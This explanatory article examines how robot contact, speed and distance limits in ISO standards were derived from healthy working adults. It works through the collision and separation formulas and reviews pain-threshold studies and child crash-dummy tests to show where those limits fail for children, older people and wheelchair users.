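# Adapting Robot and AI Safety Limits to Children, Older People and Disabled People

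## Whom robot safety rules were written for

Robots that share a room with people work within safety limits. Some limits are numerical, such as how hard a robot may press, how fast it may move and how near it may come to a person. Others are rules about what it may do or say. Committees of engineers write most of the numerical limits into technical standards, based largely on measurements of healthy working-age adults, because the first robots to work beside people did so in factories. Robots now also deliver groceries, greet hotel guests and carry things in hospitals. In these jobs they meet children, people in their eighties and people who use wheelchairs. Technical standards have only begun to address how far the limits should change for these groups.

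Humanoids (robots with a roughly human shape) are still rare, with about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and about 82,000 projected for 2026, according to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026). The paper also quotes Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in daily life within five to ten years. Accidents have already happened. Ulanoff (2026), in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, responds to a video of a humanoid accidentally kicking a child in the chest. One video doesn't show how often this happens, but it does illustrate how a person's height affects where a robot hits them, since the same kick would probably have hit an adult in the thigh.

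### One robot, four people

A family might have a wheeled robot with one arm that carries laundry and fetches drinks around the home. Its maker has tuned it for a healthy adult. It drives at walking pace, stops at a fixed distance from anyone in its path, and keeps the force of its arm below pain onset, the level at which a person first reports slight pain. These settings work well enough for a healthy woman of 35, who hears the robot and steps aside. If the arm does touch her, it touches her hip and she pulls away.

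A robot arm that brushes a woman's hip is level with the face of her four-year-old son, who is about a metre tall. When he runs out from behind the sofa, the distance that gave the robot time to stop for a walking adult may be too short. He either doesn't understand a warning tone or thinks it is a game.

A nudge from a robot that only annoys a woman can knock over her 82-year-old mother, who has brittle bones, and the fall can break the mother's hip. Pain onset is therefore a doubtful measure of safety for the mother, because the worst outcome may have little to do with how much the contact hurts.

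The standards separate transient contact, a brief impact from which the body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, which is slow or sustained pressing and includes clamping. A wheelchair user may have bones as strong as anyone's, but he cannot sidestep, and his backrest can stop him from recoiling. A blow that would be transient for a standing person can therefore become quasi-static for a wheelchair user, pressing him against the chair.

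The obvious remedy of applying the strictest limits to everybody would make the robot move very slowly, stop whenever a person is close and never hand anyone a hot drink. The neighbour, who might want such a robot precisely to bring him things he cannot reach, would get no help from it. Over-restriction, which means denying a person help or information without a matching gain in safety, is itself a failure.

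### Hazard, risk and constraint

Safety engineers give a few ordinary words fixed meanings. *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", wording it takes from the general standard on machine safety. Harm is injury or damage to health. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The draft defines a hazardous force or speed as one that creates an unacceptable risk. It sets no number for either, so the same push can be hazardous for a grandmother and harmless for her daughter.

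The method for rating risk also leaves room for designers to assume a healthy adult. Designers following the draft decide how reliable a safety function, such as an automatic stop, must be by determining the severity of the possible harm, the probability that the hazardous event occurs, and the possibility of avoiding it. All three depend on the person. A child is more likely than an adult to run into the robot, less able to get out of its way, and more likely to be hit on the head. A designer who rates the risk for a healthy adult may well specify a stop function that is too unreliable for the home where the robot is used.

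A safety constraint is a limit that a system must keep to whatever its task. Contact constraints cap force and pressure, and distance constraints keep a gap between the robot and people. But many risks in a home involve no collision. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where one resident tells a humanoid to run a bath, "nice and toasty", and another asks for water to take with pills. The bath calls for a constraint on permitted actions, here a maximum water temperature, because a person with poor feeling in the legs may not notice a scald in time. Refusing to bring the water would protect nobody, but the pills may call for a constraint on speech if the resident then asks whether a double dose would hurt.

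A constraint profile is the full set of constraints that a system applies to a given person or setting. The default profile is the one it uses when it does not know who is present, which will happen often in a house with visitors.

Profiles based on age or diagnosis only approximate vulnerability, which also depends on the task and the place. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025), a study of what residents, therapists and other stakeholders want from such robots, reports that one therapist wanted a robot that residents could lean on for support while it guided them to the therapy room. A robot that gives way when touched is safer for passers-by but dangerous for a resident who is leaning on it. Residents did not mind a robot overtaking them in the corridor so long as it did not push them aside. The study distinguishes physical safety from psychological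 safety, meaning the avoidance of stress and discomfort, but finds that they are linked, because an unexpected fright could put a frail resident in danger. The same resident would face almost no risk while sitting in an armchair with the robot on the far side of the room.

Age is an unreliable guide to frailty. Some 82-year-olds still cycle, and some 50-year-olds have fragile bones. A system that goes by age alone will restrict the cyclist unnecessarily and treat the 50-year-old as robust. The second error is a missed detection, meaning that the system fails to identify a person who needs stricter limits.

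### Which standard covers whom

The safety standard for factory robots is ISO 10218. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), excludes healthcare robots, aids for the physically impaired, consumer products, and any use "when the public, all ages or non-working adults have access". The standard covers people according to their employment, regardless of frailty, so it applies to a 64-year-old machinist with osteoporosis but not to her healthy retired husband.

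The contact limits come from an industrial technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices -- Collaborative robots* (2016). It does not apply to non-industrial robots, although its principles can be useful elsewhere. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 reaffirms its approach, and *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes the specification as still the main technical guideline in the field. ISO's committee draft on mobile robots also excludes non-industrial settings and refers readers to ISO 13482.

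ISO 13482 is therefore the standard that applies in the home. The edition in force, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers robots that improve the quality of life of their users "irrespective of age or capability". But it has no agreed impact limits for those users. According to its scope statement, no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for impacts existed when the standard was published.

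The 2024 draft of the second edition widens the scope from personal care robots to personal and professional service robots. It adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that ride in lifts, and drops those on robots that carry people. Toys and medical devices remain excluded, as in 2014, so other rules cover some of the robots closest to children and disabled people.

The draft's opening clauses mention older people and children in a footnote to the list of standards from which designers may borrow. A designer who uses data from the marked standards "shall" consider whether they suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". In ISO's vocabulary, "shall" marks a requirement, but the designer is only required to consider the question, and the footnote supplies no other figures. The footnote is attached to ISO 13855, which deals with the speed at which people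 approach a machine, and apparently to ISO 15534, on ergonomic design. It does not cover the references on gaps that prevent crushing or on distances that keep limbs out of danger, although a child's fingers and arms fit through smaller openings than an adult's.

A possible source of better numbers is ISO's draft technical report on contact with machinery of every kind, *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts* (2025). It lists consumers among the people it may affect, where a machine is meant for them, but it "focuses on limits for adults". It sets no limits for contact above the shoulders, which the designer must prevent altogether. For a four-year-old, that rules out any contact higher than about 80 centimetres from the floor, roughly the height of a table. The report also excludes what happens after the first contact, giving falls as an example, and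 a fall is the main danger for the grandmother.

The successor to the 2016 specification, ISO's *Collaborative Safety*, looks more promising by its title, since the first part, ISO 15066-1, is to deal with "biomechanical thresholds and data". The project's public record has no statement of scope, so it is unclear whether children and older people will be covered. A committee that wanted to add them would have its best chance in this project, while the text is still at an early stage.

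ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is to hold the requirements that service and industrial robots have in common. Under its draft scope, service robots can be used with "any age or ability". Oddly, the same scope excludes industrial robots covered by ISO 10218 and service robots covered by ISO 13482, so the standard seems meant to cover what those two leave out and to serve as a common base for them. It would not override either one. ISO classes it as a type-B standard, which applies across many machines, while ISO 13482 is a type-C standard, which applies to one class of machine. Where the two types differ, type C takes precedence.

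| Document | Setting | People covered | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Industry | Working adults | Published February 2025 |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Industry, robots working beside people | Working adults | Published 2016 |
| ISO 13482, first edition | Personal care | Any age or capability | In force since 2014 |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Personal and professional service | No age limit; footnote on elderly people and children | Final draft, in the approval phase |
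| ISO/DTR 21260 | All machinery | Adults | Draft, back with the committee |
| ISO 15066-1 | Contact with robots and moving machine parts | Not stated | Project since June 2025 |
| ISO 25874 | Common to service and industrial robots | Any age or ability, for service robots | Second working draft, April 2026 |

### The dispute over the new ISO 13482

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, criticized the second edition in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (19 May 2026). Lee argued that it acknowledges the hardest problems but leaves them to advisory language or future editions. The magazine's introduction says more broadly that the edition sets no limits, proposes no testing methods and has no means of enforcement.

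That criticism is too broad. The 2024 draft has separate clauses on collisions, intended contact, mental stress and autonomous decisions, and most of its hazard clauses end with a part on verification and validation. A binding annex sets performance requirements for safety functions. ISO also published a companion report in 2020 with test methods for the first edition, including tests of collision injury parameters and force control.

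Lee himself writes more carefully of missing compliance criteria and test methods "for the hazards produced by the human-robot relationship". The robot changes what the person does, and the person's reaction changes what the robot perceives and does next. For example, an old man who hears a machine behind him may hurry and stumble as a result. A force test on the robot would not detect that risk. The criticism is strong on this point, though Lee does not describe a workable test, and one would be hard to write.

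He also asks whose gait sets the baseline for normal behaviour and who gets to decide. He points out that older adults are often the main intended users of care robots, yet the working groups do not systematically include them. The footnote on elderly people and children supports his point, since it lets each manufacturer decide.

The committee does not appear to have answered Lee in public. Its members hardly dispute the aim, though agreeing on it does not set a force limit for a four-year-old. A few months before the interview, Paul Yu, an engineer in ISO's working group on service robots, wrote in Intertek's *How Robotics Safety and Design Shape Human Trust* (2026) that such a robot has to stay safe around children who run suddenly and elderly people who walk slowly, and even when someone handles it "incorrectly".

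### What European law adds

A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. In the European Union, most robots are covered by machinery law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, will soon replace a 2006 directive and sets health and safety requirements for the design and construction of machinery. Unlike the factory standard, it applies beyond the workplace and is meant to protect people in general, "in particular consumers and professional" users.

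The Regulation's Annex III contains the essential requirements, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. Manufacturers must meet these requirements and show that they have, following specified assessment procedures for the categories of machinery in Annex I. The main provisions apply from 20 January 2027. DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance body, stresses that manufacturers apply only the old directive before that date and only the Regulation from then on.

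The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has one annex that relates its clauses to the essential requirements of the old directive and another that relates them to those of the Regulation. Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A gap in the standard, such as its lack of figures for children, can then become a gap in the protection the law provides in practice.

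The law does not yet fully cover robots that rely on AI to notice people. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Machinery Regulation is meant to address new risks from autonomous mobile machinery and AI. More specific duties were to come from the EU's AI Act, but in May 2026 a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took machinery and its AI safety components out of that act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems, as Ståhl and Romani (2026) report in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. The Commission has until August 2028 to write the AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation instead. Ståhl and Romani give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake never engages, and which keeps no record that could explain the failure. Manufacturers can use AI Act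 standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that a standard cannot create a protection the law does not guarantee. A household robot that goes on sale in spring 2027 will have to satisfy the Machinery Regulation, possibly more than a year before there are rules for the software meant to detect a child in its path.

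## How contact and distance limits are calculated for adult workers

Since ISO 13482 has no agreed impact limits, a manufacturer of home robots will probably borrow them from ISO/TS 15066, which covers four ways for people and robots to share a workspace. The robot can stop when someone comes in, a worker can guide it by hand, it can stay far enough away to stop in time, or it can move gently enough for a collision to be tolerable. The third method requires a minimum distance and the fourth requires a maximum speed, and engineers calculate both from figures that describe an adult at work.

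### The pain measurements

The pressure limits in the specification come from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers slowly pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, from the forehead to the calf, and recorded the pressure at which pain began. The probe was an aluminium block 14 millimetres square with rounded edges.

Much of a robot is broad or padded, though, and a broad surface can strain deep tissue without putting high pressure on any part of the skin. ISO/TS 15066 therefore limits total force as well as pressure, and a robot must stay within both limits. For the breastbone, the limits are 120 newtons (N) per square centimetre and 140 N, about the weight of a 14-kilogram suitcase. The pressure limit is the stricter one only when the contact area is below about 1.2 square centimetres.

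The force limits, by contrast, were drawn from 180 publications by DGUV's research institute, according to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide that reprints both sets of limits. They refer to injuries below level 1 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which is a minor injury. The 140 N limit for the chest is therefore an estimate from the injury literature, although people often describe the whole table as pain limits. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* attributes the force limits to the Mainz study as well, but DGUV's account is probably more reliable because DGUV commissioned that study.

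The research institute Fraunhofer IFF has pointed out that nobody had checked the force limits in experiments on people when the specification appeared. Its engineers and a group of physicians in Magdeburg then ran the experiments. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes tests on 112 adults of German working age, defined as 16 to 67.

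To imitate pinching, the experimenters used an algometer, a rod they wound forward with a hand crank at 1 mm per second. The participant held a switch and pressed it at the first slight pain, which made the rod spring back. To imitate impacts, the experimenters swung a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg, about the mass involved when a collaborative robot hits someone. They raised its speed in steps of 0.05 m/s, or 0.01 m/s for the head, until the participant said "stop". They took the midpoint between the last two blows as the pain threshold, because the true value lay somewhere between them. Participants wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones so that they would not tense their muscles before each blow.

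Behrens and Pliske (2019) say in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, the final report of the same research, that they first turned away everyone beyond employable age. Physicians then examined the rest and accepted only people without existing conditions that might cause complications or distort the results. The physicians also ruled out tests on the neck muscle, because a blow there could affect nearby nerves and make someone faint. These precautions were sensible, and no participant suffered even a slight injury, but the selection criteria also excluded most of the people for whom a home robot would need different limits.

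The proposed limits from these tests at the breastbone are 80 N for blunt pinching and 110 N for a blunt impact, compared with 140 N and 280 N in the 2016 specification. The new impact limit is based on only ten women and ten men, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 81 to 138 N, but even the top of that range is about half the specification's limit.

The Mainz pressures may be too high as well. When Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz procedure on a control group of eleven people, the Mainz 90th percentiles were on average nearly three times as high as theirs. The widest gap was at the abdomen, where the Mainz pressure corresponds to a force of about 335 N but the Mainz team reported 36 N. Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, but a Korean study of 90 men that used the same kind of probe produced results much closer to the Magdeburg ones than to the Mainz ones.

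### What a 75th-percentile limit means

To find a 75th-percentile limit, researchers rank people's pain onsets from lowest to highest and take the value three quarters of the way up. Three in four people have therefore felt pain at or below the limit, so it protects only the least sensitive quarter. The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 follow this rule, and Behrens and colleagues adopted it to match.

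The limits also depend on the mix of men and women in the group. Men's pain thresholds were higher than women's at many body sites, so the Magdeburg researchers included sex in their statistical model and calculated the limits for a workforce that is 70% male. On their fitted curve for blunt pinching at the breastbone, the median pain onset is about 37 N for women and 70 N for men. The same curve implies that a force at the proposed limit of 80 N would cause pain in roughly 93% of women and 61% of men. In a group with equal numbers of men and women, the 75th percentile of pain onset would be about 71 N. For three quarters of the 70% male group to feel no pain, the limit would have to fall to about 42 N.

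These percentages are calculated from a curve fitted to data from about 40 people, so the exact values are not very reliable. They still show that, even among healthy adults, protection depends heavily on who is in the sample and which percentile a committee picks.

### The dispute over pain as a limit

A rule that lets most people feel slight pain is defensible only if pain begins well before injury. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, the Korean study of 90 men, that limits are based on pain because accurate data on mild injury in living people do not exist and collecting them would raise ethical problems. They reason that pain comes before mild injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone.

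Behrens and colleagues cite initial findings from other studies on volunteers, which suggest that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force at which pain begins. This factor is provisional because, at the time of writing, they knew of only one pilot study that had examined the onset of injury in several people. They expect limits based on pain onset to make robots slow, and they call for a discussion about using the onset of injury instead.

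For *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact* (2022), Han, Park and colleagues pressed on 29 body sites in 40 healthy men in their twenties, continuing past pain onset until the men could bear no more. At the breastbone, the 75th percentile was about 50 N for pain onset and 246 N for maximum bearable pain. A few men had redness or minor bruising afterwards, but the specialist who examined them found that none needed hospital treatment. Han and colleagues conclude that a limit based on bearable pain would make robots more productive with little extra risk.

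Part of this argument does not apply to the 2016 force limits, which already exceed the measured pain onset at the breastbone. Three times the Magdeburg figure for pinching is 240 N, well above the 140 N in the specification. For impacts, three times the figure is 330 N, and the specification allows 280 N. If the factor of three holds, an impact at the current limit uses up most of the margin between pain and a bruise. The complaint about excessive caution applies better to the proposed new limits, which are true pain limits and would slow robots considerably.

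The case for a higher limit is reasonable for a healthy man of 25, since a small bruise heals and a slow robot costs money every day. Han and colleagues also say their criterion would suit "various other environments" besides industry, but their evidence doesn't support that, because they excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure, musculoskeletal disease or metal implants, all of whom live in ordinary homes. Someone with fragile bones or poor sensation may have no safe margin between pain and injury.

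The definition of pain also varies between studies. The Magdeburg participants stopped at the first slight pain. Park and colleagues used 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale, which they described to volunteers as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. They also found that thresholds were 3 to 33% lower in men under 30 than in older men, depending on the body site. A limit in newtons therefore depends on the instructions participants receive and on who volunteers.

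DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* sets the permitted strain at either the pain threshold or the onset of injury, such as swelling or a small bruise, depending on the collision risk of the application. DGUV has submitted the Magdeburg results to the standards committees for the next revision. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the part of the factory standard that covers complete robot systems, adopted the 2016 contact limits unchanged.

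### From a force to a speed

Engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit because a robot's controller can set the robot's speed before an unexpected collision but not the force of the collision, which depends on what the robot hits. The conversion uses a model in which two masses collide with a spring between them.

The first mass, $m_R$, is the effective mass of the robot, the share of its mass that takes part in the collision at the point of contact, and it moves at speed $v$. The second, $m_H$, is the effective mass of the body part, which is at rest. The spring represents the soft tissue, and its stiffness $k$ is the force needed per unit of compression.

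When the robot arrives, the spring compresses and the body part starts to move. Compression is greatest when both masses have the same speed, $v_*$. Total momentum stays the same throughout, so

$$m_R v = (m_R + m_H)\,v_*$$

The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the impact. The difference is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} m_R v^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(m_R + m_H)\,v_*^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

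The quantity $\mu$ is the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. The missing energy has gone into the spring. A spring under force $F$ stores energy $F^2/2k$, so the force peaks where $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = F^2/2k$. Setting $F$ to the highest permitted force and solving for speed gives

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\,\mu}}$$

The permitted speed doubles if the permitted force doubles, and halves if the tissue is four times as stiff. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* sets out the same steps, although its final formula for the speed limit has a misprint. It also clears up a common confusion by explaining that the limit doesn't depend on whether the collision is elastic, because the force peaks at the moment of greatest compression, before the two masses could bounce apart.

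The same review's conclusion about contact area is more doubtful. It says that because force is pressure times area, a robot touching someone over two square centimetres could move twice as fast as one touching over one. Behrens and Pliske describe a permissible force that rises with contact area only until it reaches the force limit, then stays there. On the breastbone, it reaches that limit at about 1.2 square centimetres under the 2016 limits. A wider contact does not allow the robot to move faster, because the force limit protects the deeper tissue.

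### The adult chest, worked through

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's body values. For the chest, these are a force of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. DGUV lists the same force and stiffness.

The 140 N limit applies to quasi-static contact. For transient contact, the specification doubles it to 280 N because the body tolerates a short load better than a long one. DGUV took this factor from earlier publications, which suggested a multiplier of at least two. The specification allows no such increase for the skull, forehead and face. The Magdeburg measurements give an average factor of 1.8 for blunt contact but only about 1.4 at the breastbone, where doubling the limit therefore looks generous.

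The specification also has a simple rule for the robot's effective mass, which is half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of whatever it carries. An arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load therefore has an effective mass of 10 kg.

With a chest of 40 kg and a robot of 10 kg, the reduced mass is 400 divided by 50, or 8 kg. In units of metres, the stiffness is 25,000 N/m. The speed limit for a person who is free to recoil is then

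$$v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{25{,}000 \times 8}} \approx 0.63 \text{ m/s}$$

This is a slow stroll. In the model, the chest gives way by about 11 millimetres and absorbs 1.6 joules.

If the same person has their back against a wall, the chest cannot move away, which is equivalent to giving it infinite mass. The reduced mass becomes the full 10 kg of the robot, and the limit falls to 280 divided by the square root of 250,000, or 0.56 m/s. The drop is small because a 40 kg chest hardly moves even when it is free to. Losing the freedom to recoil makes far more difference for a hand, which has an effective mass of 0.6 kg.

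The wall also affects which force limit applies. DGUV allows a brief peak up to the transient limit during clamping, provided that the sustained force stays within the quasi-static limit. The robot may therefore make contact at 0.56 m/s but must then quickly reduce its force to 140 N. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* recommends using the quasi-static limit from the start wherever clamping is possible, which halves the speed to 0.28 m/s. The second approach seems wiser for a home, where there may be no open space behind the person.

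The table applies the formula to the same 10 kg robot. The rows with the Magdeburg limits still use the specification's stiffness of 25 N per millimetre, which might change if a committee adopted the new limits.

| Contact | Force limit | Reduced mass | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 N | 8 kg | 0.63 m/s |
| Chest against a wall, brief peak | 280 N | 10 kg | 0.56 m/s |
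| Chest against a wall, sustained limit | 140 N | 10 kg | 0.28 m/s |
| Chest, free to recoil, Magdeburg limit | 110 N | 8 kg | 0.25 m/s |
| Chest against a wall, Magdeburg pinching limit | 80 N | 10 kg | 0.16 m/s |
| Face, free to recoil | 65 N | 3.1 kg | 0.14 m/s |

The choice of force limit changes the permitted robot speed far more than having a wall behind the person does. For a healthy adult standing in the open and free to recoil, using the measured pain onset instead of the literature estimate as the force limit cuts the permitted speed by 60%.

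The specification's strictest limits are for the face, so a robot that cannot detect which part of a person it might hit has to apply those limits everywhere. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* calculates the resulting speed limits for the Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm, as 0.15 m/s for a free collision and 0.10 m/s if the head might be clamped. Factories avoid the problem through layout. DGUV tells designers to keep the head and neck out of the robot's working area, which is practical when everyone who comes near is an adult standing at a bench.

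Many roboticists also think the resulting speeds are too low because the rule for the robot's mass often overestimates it. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call the speed limit "severely conservative", partly for this reason. The arm's effective mass, which is the mass a person feels in a collision, depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. In the chest example, the speed limit would be 0.84 m/s if the effective mass were 5 kg and 0.48 m/s if it were 20 kg. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi use this dependence to design a controller that makes the arm behave as if it were lighter, and their simulated robots could move faster within the same limits. In some postures, however, the effective mass is greater than the rule predicts, and the calculated speed is then too high.

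### Keeping a distance instead

The other calculation aims to prevent contact while the robot is moving. The robot watches the gap between itself and the person and begins to stop when the gap shrinks to the protective separation distance. ISO/TS 15066 builds this distance from the ground that each party covers before the robot is still. Grouping the allowances for sensor error together, the formula is

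$$S = v_H (T_r + T_s) + v_R T_r + B + C + Z$$

Here $v_H$ is the person's approach speed and $v_R$ is the robot's speed. $T_r$ is the reaction time, from the moment the person crosses the threshold until the brakes engage, and $T_s$ is the time the robot then takes to stop. $B$ is the distance the robot travels while braking. $C$ allows for a hand or arm that is ahead of the body part the sensor has detected, and $Z$ allows for errors in locating the person and the robot.

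If the robot does not measure the person's speed, the designer must assume that the person is moving directly towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. This figure comes from ISO 13855 and is a brisk walking speed, a little under 6 km/h.

A robot moving at 1 m/s might need 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. A person walking toward it covers 0.64 m in those 0.4 seconds. The robot covers 0.1 m before its brakes engage. With steady braking, it then averages 0.5 m/s and travels another 0.15 m. The total is 0.89 m, before the allowances for reach and sensor error.

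The person's own walking accounts for over 70% of this distance. Every tenth of a second that slower processing adds to the reaction time increases the distance by 0.26 m. Driving at 0.5 m/s with equally strong brakes reduces it to about 0.49 m, because the robot covers less ground and stops in half the time. Even so, a robot with these settings would have to stop or slow down whenever someone passed it in a narrow corridor.

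The distance formula has an advantage for people who cannot see, hear or react quickly, because it assumes that they keep walking straight ahead and does not require them to respond. Nearly every term in the contact formula, however, depends on the person's body.

### What the formulas take for granted about the person

The following table lists the assumptions about the person in both calculations, including those that come from the data or from the way the formulas are usually applied.

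| Part of the calculation | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|
| Pain and force limits | Is a healthy adult, about as sensitive and robust as the people behind the data |
| Pain as a stand-in for injury | Feels pain well before any harm occurs |
| Doubled limit for brief contact | Can recoil, so that the load lasts under half a second |
| Tissue stiffness | Has adult tissue, with one value for a whole body region |
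| Effective mass of the body part | Has an adult's build and, for blows to the legs, is standing |
| Choice of body part | Is tall enough for the robot to miss the head |
| Speed at impact | Is standing still, unless the designer uses relative speed |
| Result of the impact | Stays upright |
| Approach speed | Comes no faster than 1.6 m/s |
| Allowance for reach | Extends a hand or arm no further than the designer has allowed |
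| Reaction time | Is visible to the sensor as soon as they cross the threshold |
| Stopped robot | Comes to no harm by walking into it |

The speed in the contact formula is the relative speed of the person and the robot, so an adult who walks into a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s exceeds the 0.63 m/s limit for the chest. Limiting the robot's speed cannot prevent this, so rounded edges or soft covers are more useful protection.

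The table of body values also lists effective masses, which can be larger than the weight of the body part itself. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the forearm of a man of median size weighs about 1.4 kg, but ISO/TS 15066 gives it an effective mass of 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh weighs about 10 kg but is treated as 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because a standing worker cannot pull the leg away. The same person would need a different value when sitting.

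Neither formula accounts for falls. DGUV requires that the robot not knock the operator over, but the calculation has no term for balance.

Finally, these numbers, including the 0.63 m/s for the chest, are meant for workplaces with precautions that a household would struggle to copy. DGUV's guide calls for good lighting, a slip-resistant floor, sufficiently qualified and experienced operators, and supervision of anyone else who enters the shared area. It also calls for employers to consider the operator's health when they assess the workplace.

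## What changes when the person is a child

Most of the assumptions behind the adult limits do not hold for a four-year-old. He is lighter and shorter than the worker the limits assume, he may run, and he may be under the table when the robot arrives with a tray. The obvious fix would be a second set of contact limits, measured on children, but nobody appears to have published one.

An ethics committee would be very unlikely to let anyone repeat the Magdeburg pain tests on a child, who cannot properly consent. New measurements still come from young adults. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, for example, covers 37 people aged 19 to 32.

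Some engineers have therefore applied adult limits to children because they had nothing better. In *Physical Safety in Collisions Between Robots and Pedestrians*, Paez-Granados, Gonon and colleagues simulated a motorised standing wheelchair hitting a man and a child one metre tall. They divided each peak force by the adult pain threshold for the affected part of the body. They acknowledge that these thresholds do not hold for the child model, and that comparing forces with them gives "no real guarantees on safety".

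### Crash tests with a child dummy

The best evidence comes from *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (2022), in which Paez-Granados and Billard drove the same kind of wheelchair along a rail into standing dummies at a car-crash laboratory in Biel, Switzerland. The wheelchair weighed 60 kg empty, about as much as some delivery and cleaning robots, and 133 kg with a dummy riding on it. The child dummy weighed 15 kg and stood 1.05 m tall, like a child of three to five. The adult dummy weighed 81.5 kg and stood 1.8 m tall.

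The robot struck the dummies with a flat nylon plate on its front. The plate hit the child dummy on the head, chest or lower leg, because several robots already on the market could reach all three. It hit the adult dummy only on the shin, where a bumper would usually hit. The two lower speeds, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, represent a robot hitting someone who is standing still. The highest, 3.1 m/s, represents a robot travelling at 1.6 m/s and hitting a person moving towards it at 1.5 m/s.

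Car-safety engineers estimate the risk to the head from HIC15, the head injury criterion. They calculate it from the head's acceleration $a$, in multiples of gravity (g), over time $t$ in seconds:

$$\mathrm{HIC}_{15} = \max_{t_2-t_1\,\le\,0.015}\;(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a\,dt\right]^{2.5}$$

The term in square brackets is the average acceleration over a stretch of at most 15 milliseconds, and engineers use whichever stretch gives the highest result. Because this average is raised to the power of 2.5, doubling the acceleration makes HIC15 almost six times as large. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars, links a value of 500 in a small child with a 5% risk of a serious or worse injury (AIS3+). The corresponding value for an adult is 700.

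The table gives the child dummy's results. The last column covers the dummy's fall to the ground after blows to any part of the body.

| Speed at impact | Head HIC15 | Peak head acceleration | AIS3+ chest risk, 60 kg robot | AIS3+ chest risk, 133 kg robot | AIS3+ head risk from the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 10 | 30 g | 0.4% | 0.5% | 38–62% |
| 1.5 m/s | 44 | 62 g | 1.1% | 1.6% | 7–68% |
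| 3.1 m/s | 549 | 194 g | 32% | 51% | 0.3–99% |

At 3.1 m/s, the direct blow to the child's head carried a 14% risk of serious injury. The adult's main danger at that speed was a 33% risk of a moderate injury, such as a broken shin. A collision that might break an adult's leg could therefore injure a child's head or chest.

Below 1.5 m/s, the direct blows look almost harmless. In other tests, robots of 80 to 200 kg moving at 0.55 and 1.66 m/s also produced low injury risks in dummies of six- and ten-year-olds. Fujikawa, Kubota and colleagues (2013) also used a six-year-old dummy in *Estimating child collision injury based on automotive accident data for risk assessment*, but they told manufacturers to consider head injuries before bringing mobile robots near children.

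"Harmless" here means only that a serious injury is unlikely. At 1.0 m/s the lighter robot pressed on the child's chest with 361 N, above the 280 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows for a brief blow to an adult chest. The blow to the head reached 810 N, while the specification's limit for an adult face is 65 N. About 890 N from the side can break an adult's jaw. A robot could therefore pass the crash test easily and still hurt a child by exceeding these limits, which were written for factory workers.

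### The puzzle of the 0.15 m/s concussion

Paez-Granados and Billard also simulated head impacts on a computer, and concluded that a robot moving at only 0.15 m/s would concuss a child under 18 kg. This seems to contradict the table, because the real robot struck the dummy's head at 1.0 m/s, nearly seven times as fast, with a HIC15 of just 10.

Their supplementary material explains most of this. The 0.15 m/s is the robot's own speed, and the simulated child is walking towards it at 1.5 m/s, so the two meet at 1.65 m/s. The fair comparison is with the crash test at 1.5 m/s, in which the dummy's head acceleration reached 61.6 g, just under the 62 g that the simulation treats as the start of concussion. The crash tests and the simulation agree fairly well on the impact itself, but the crash-test risks count only serious injuries, and many concussions are classed as less severe.

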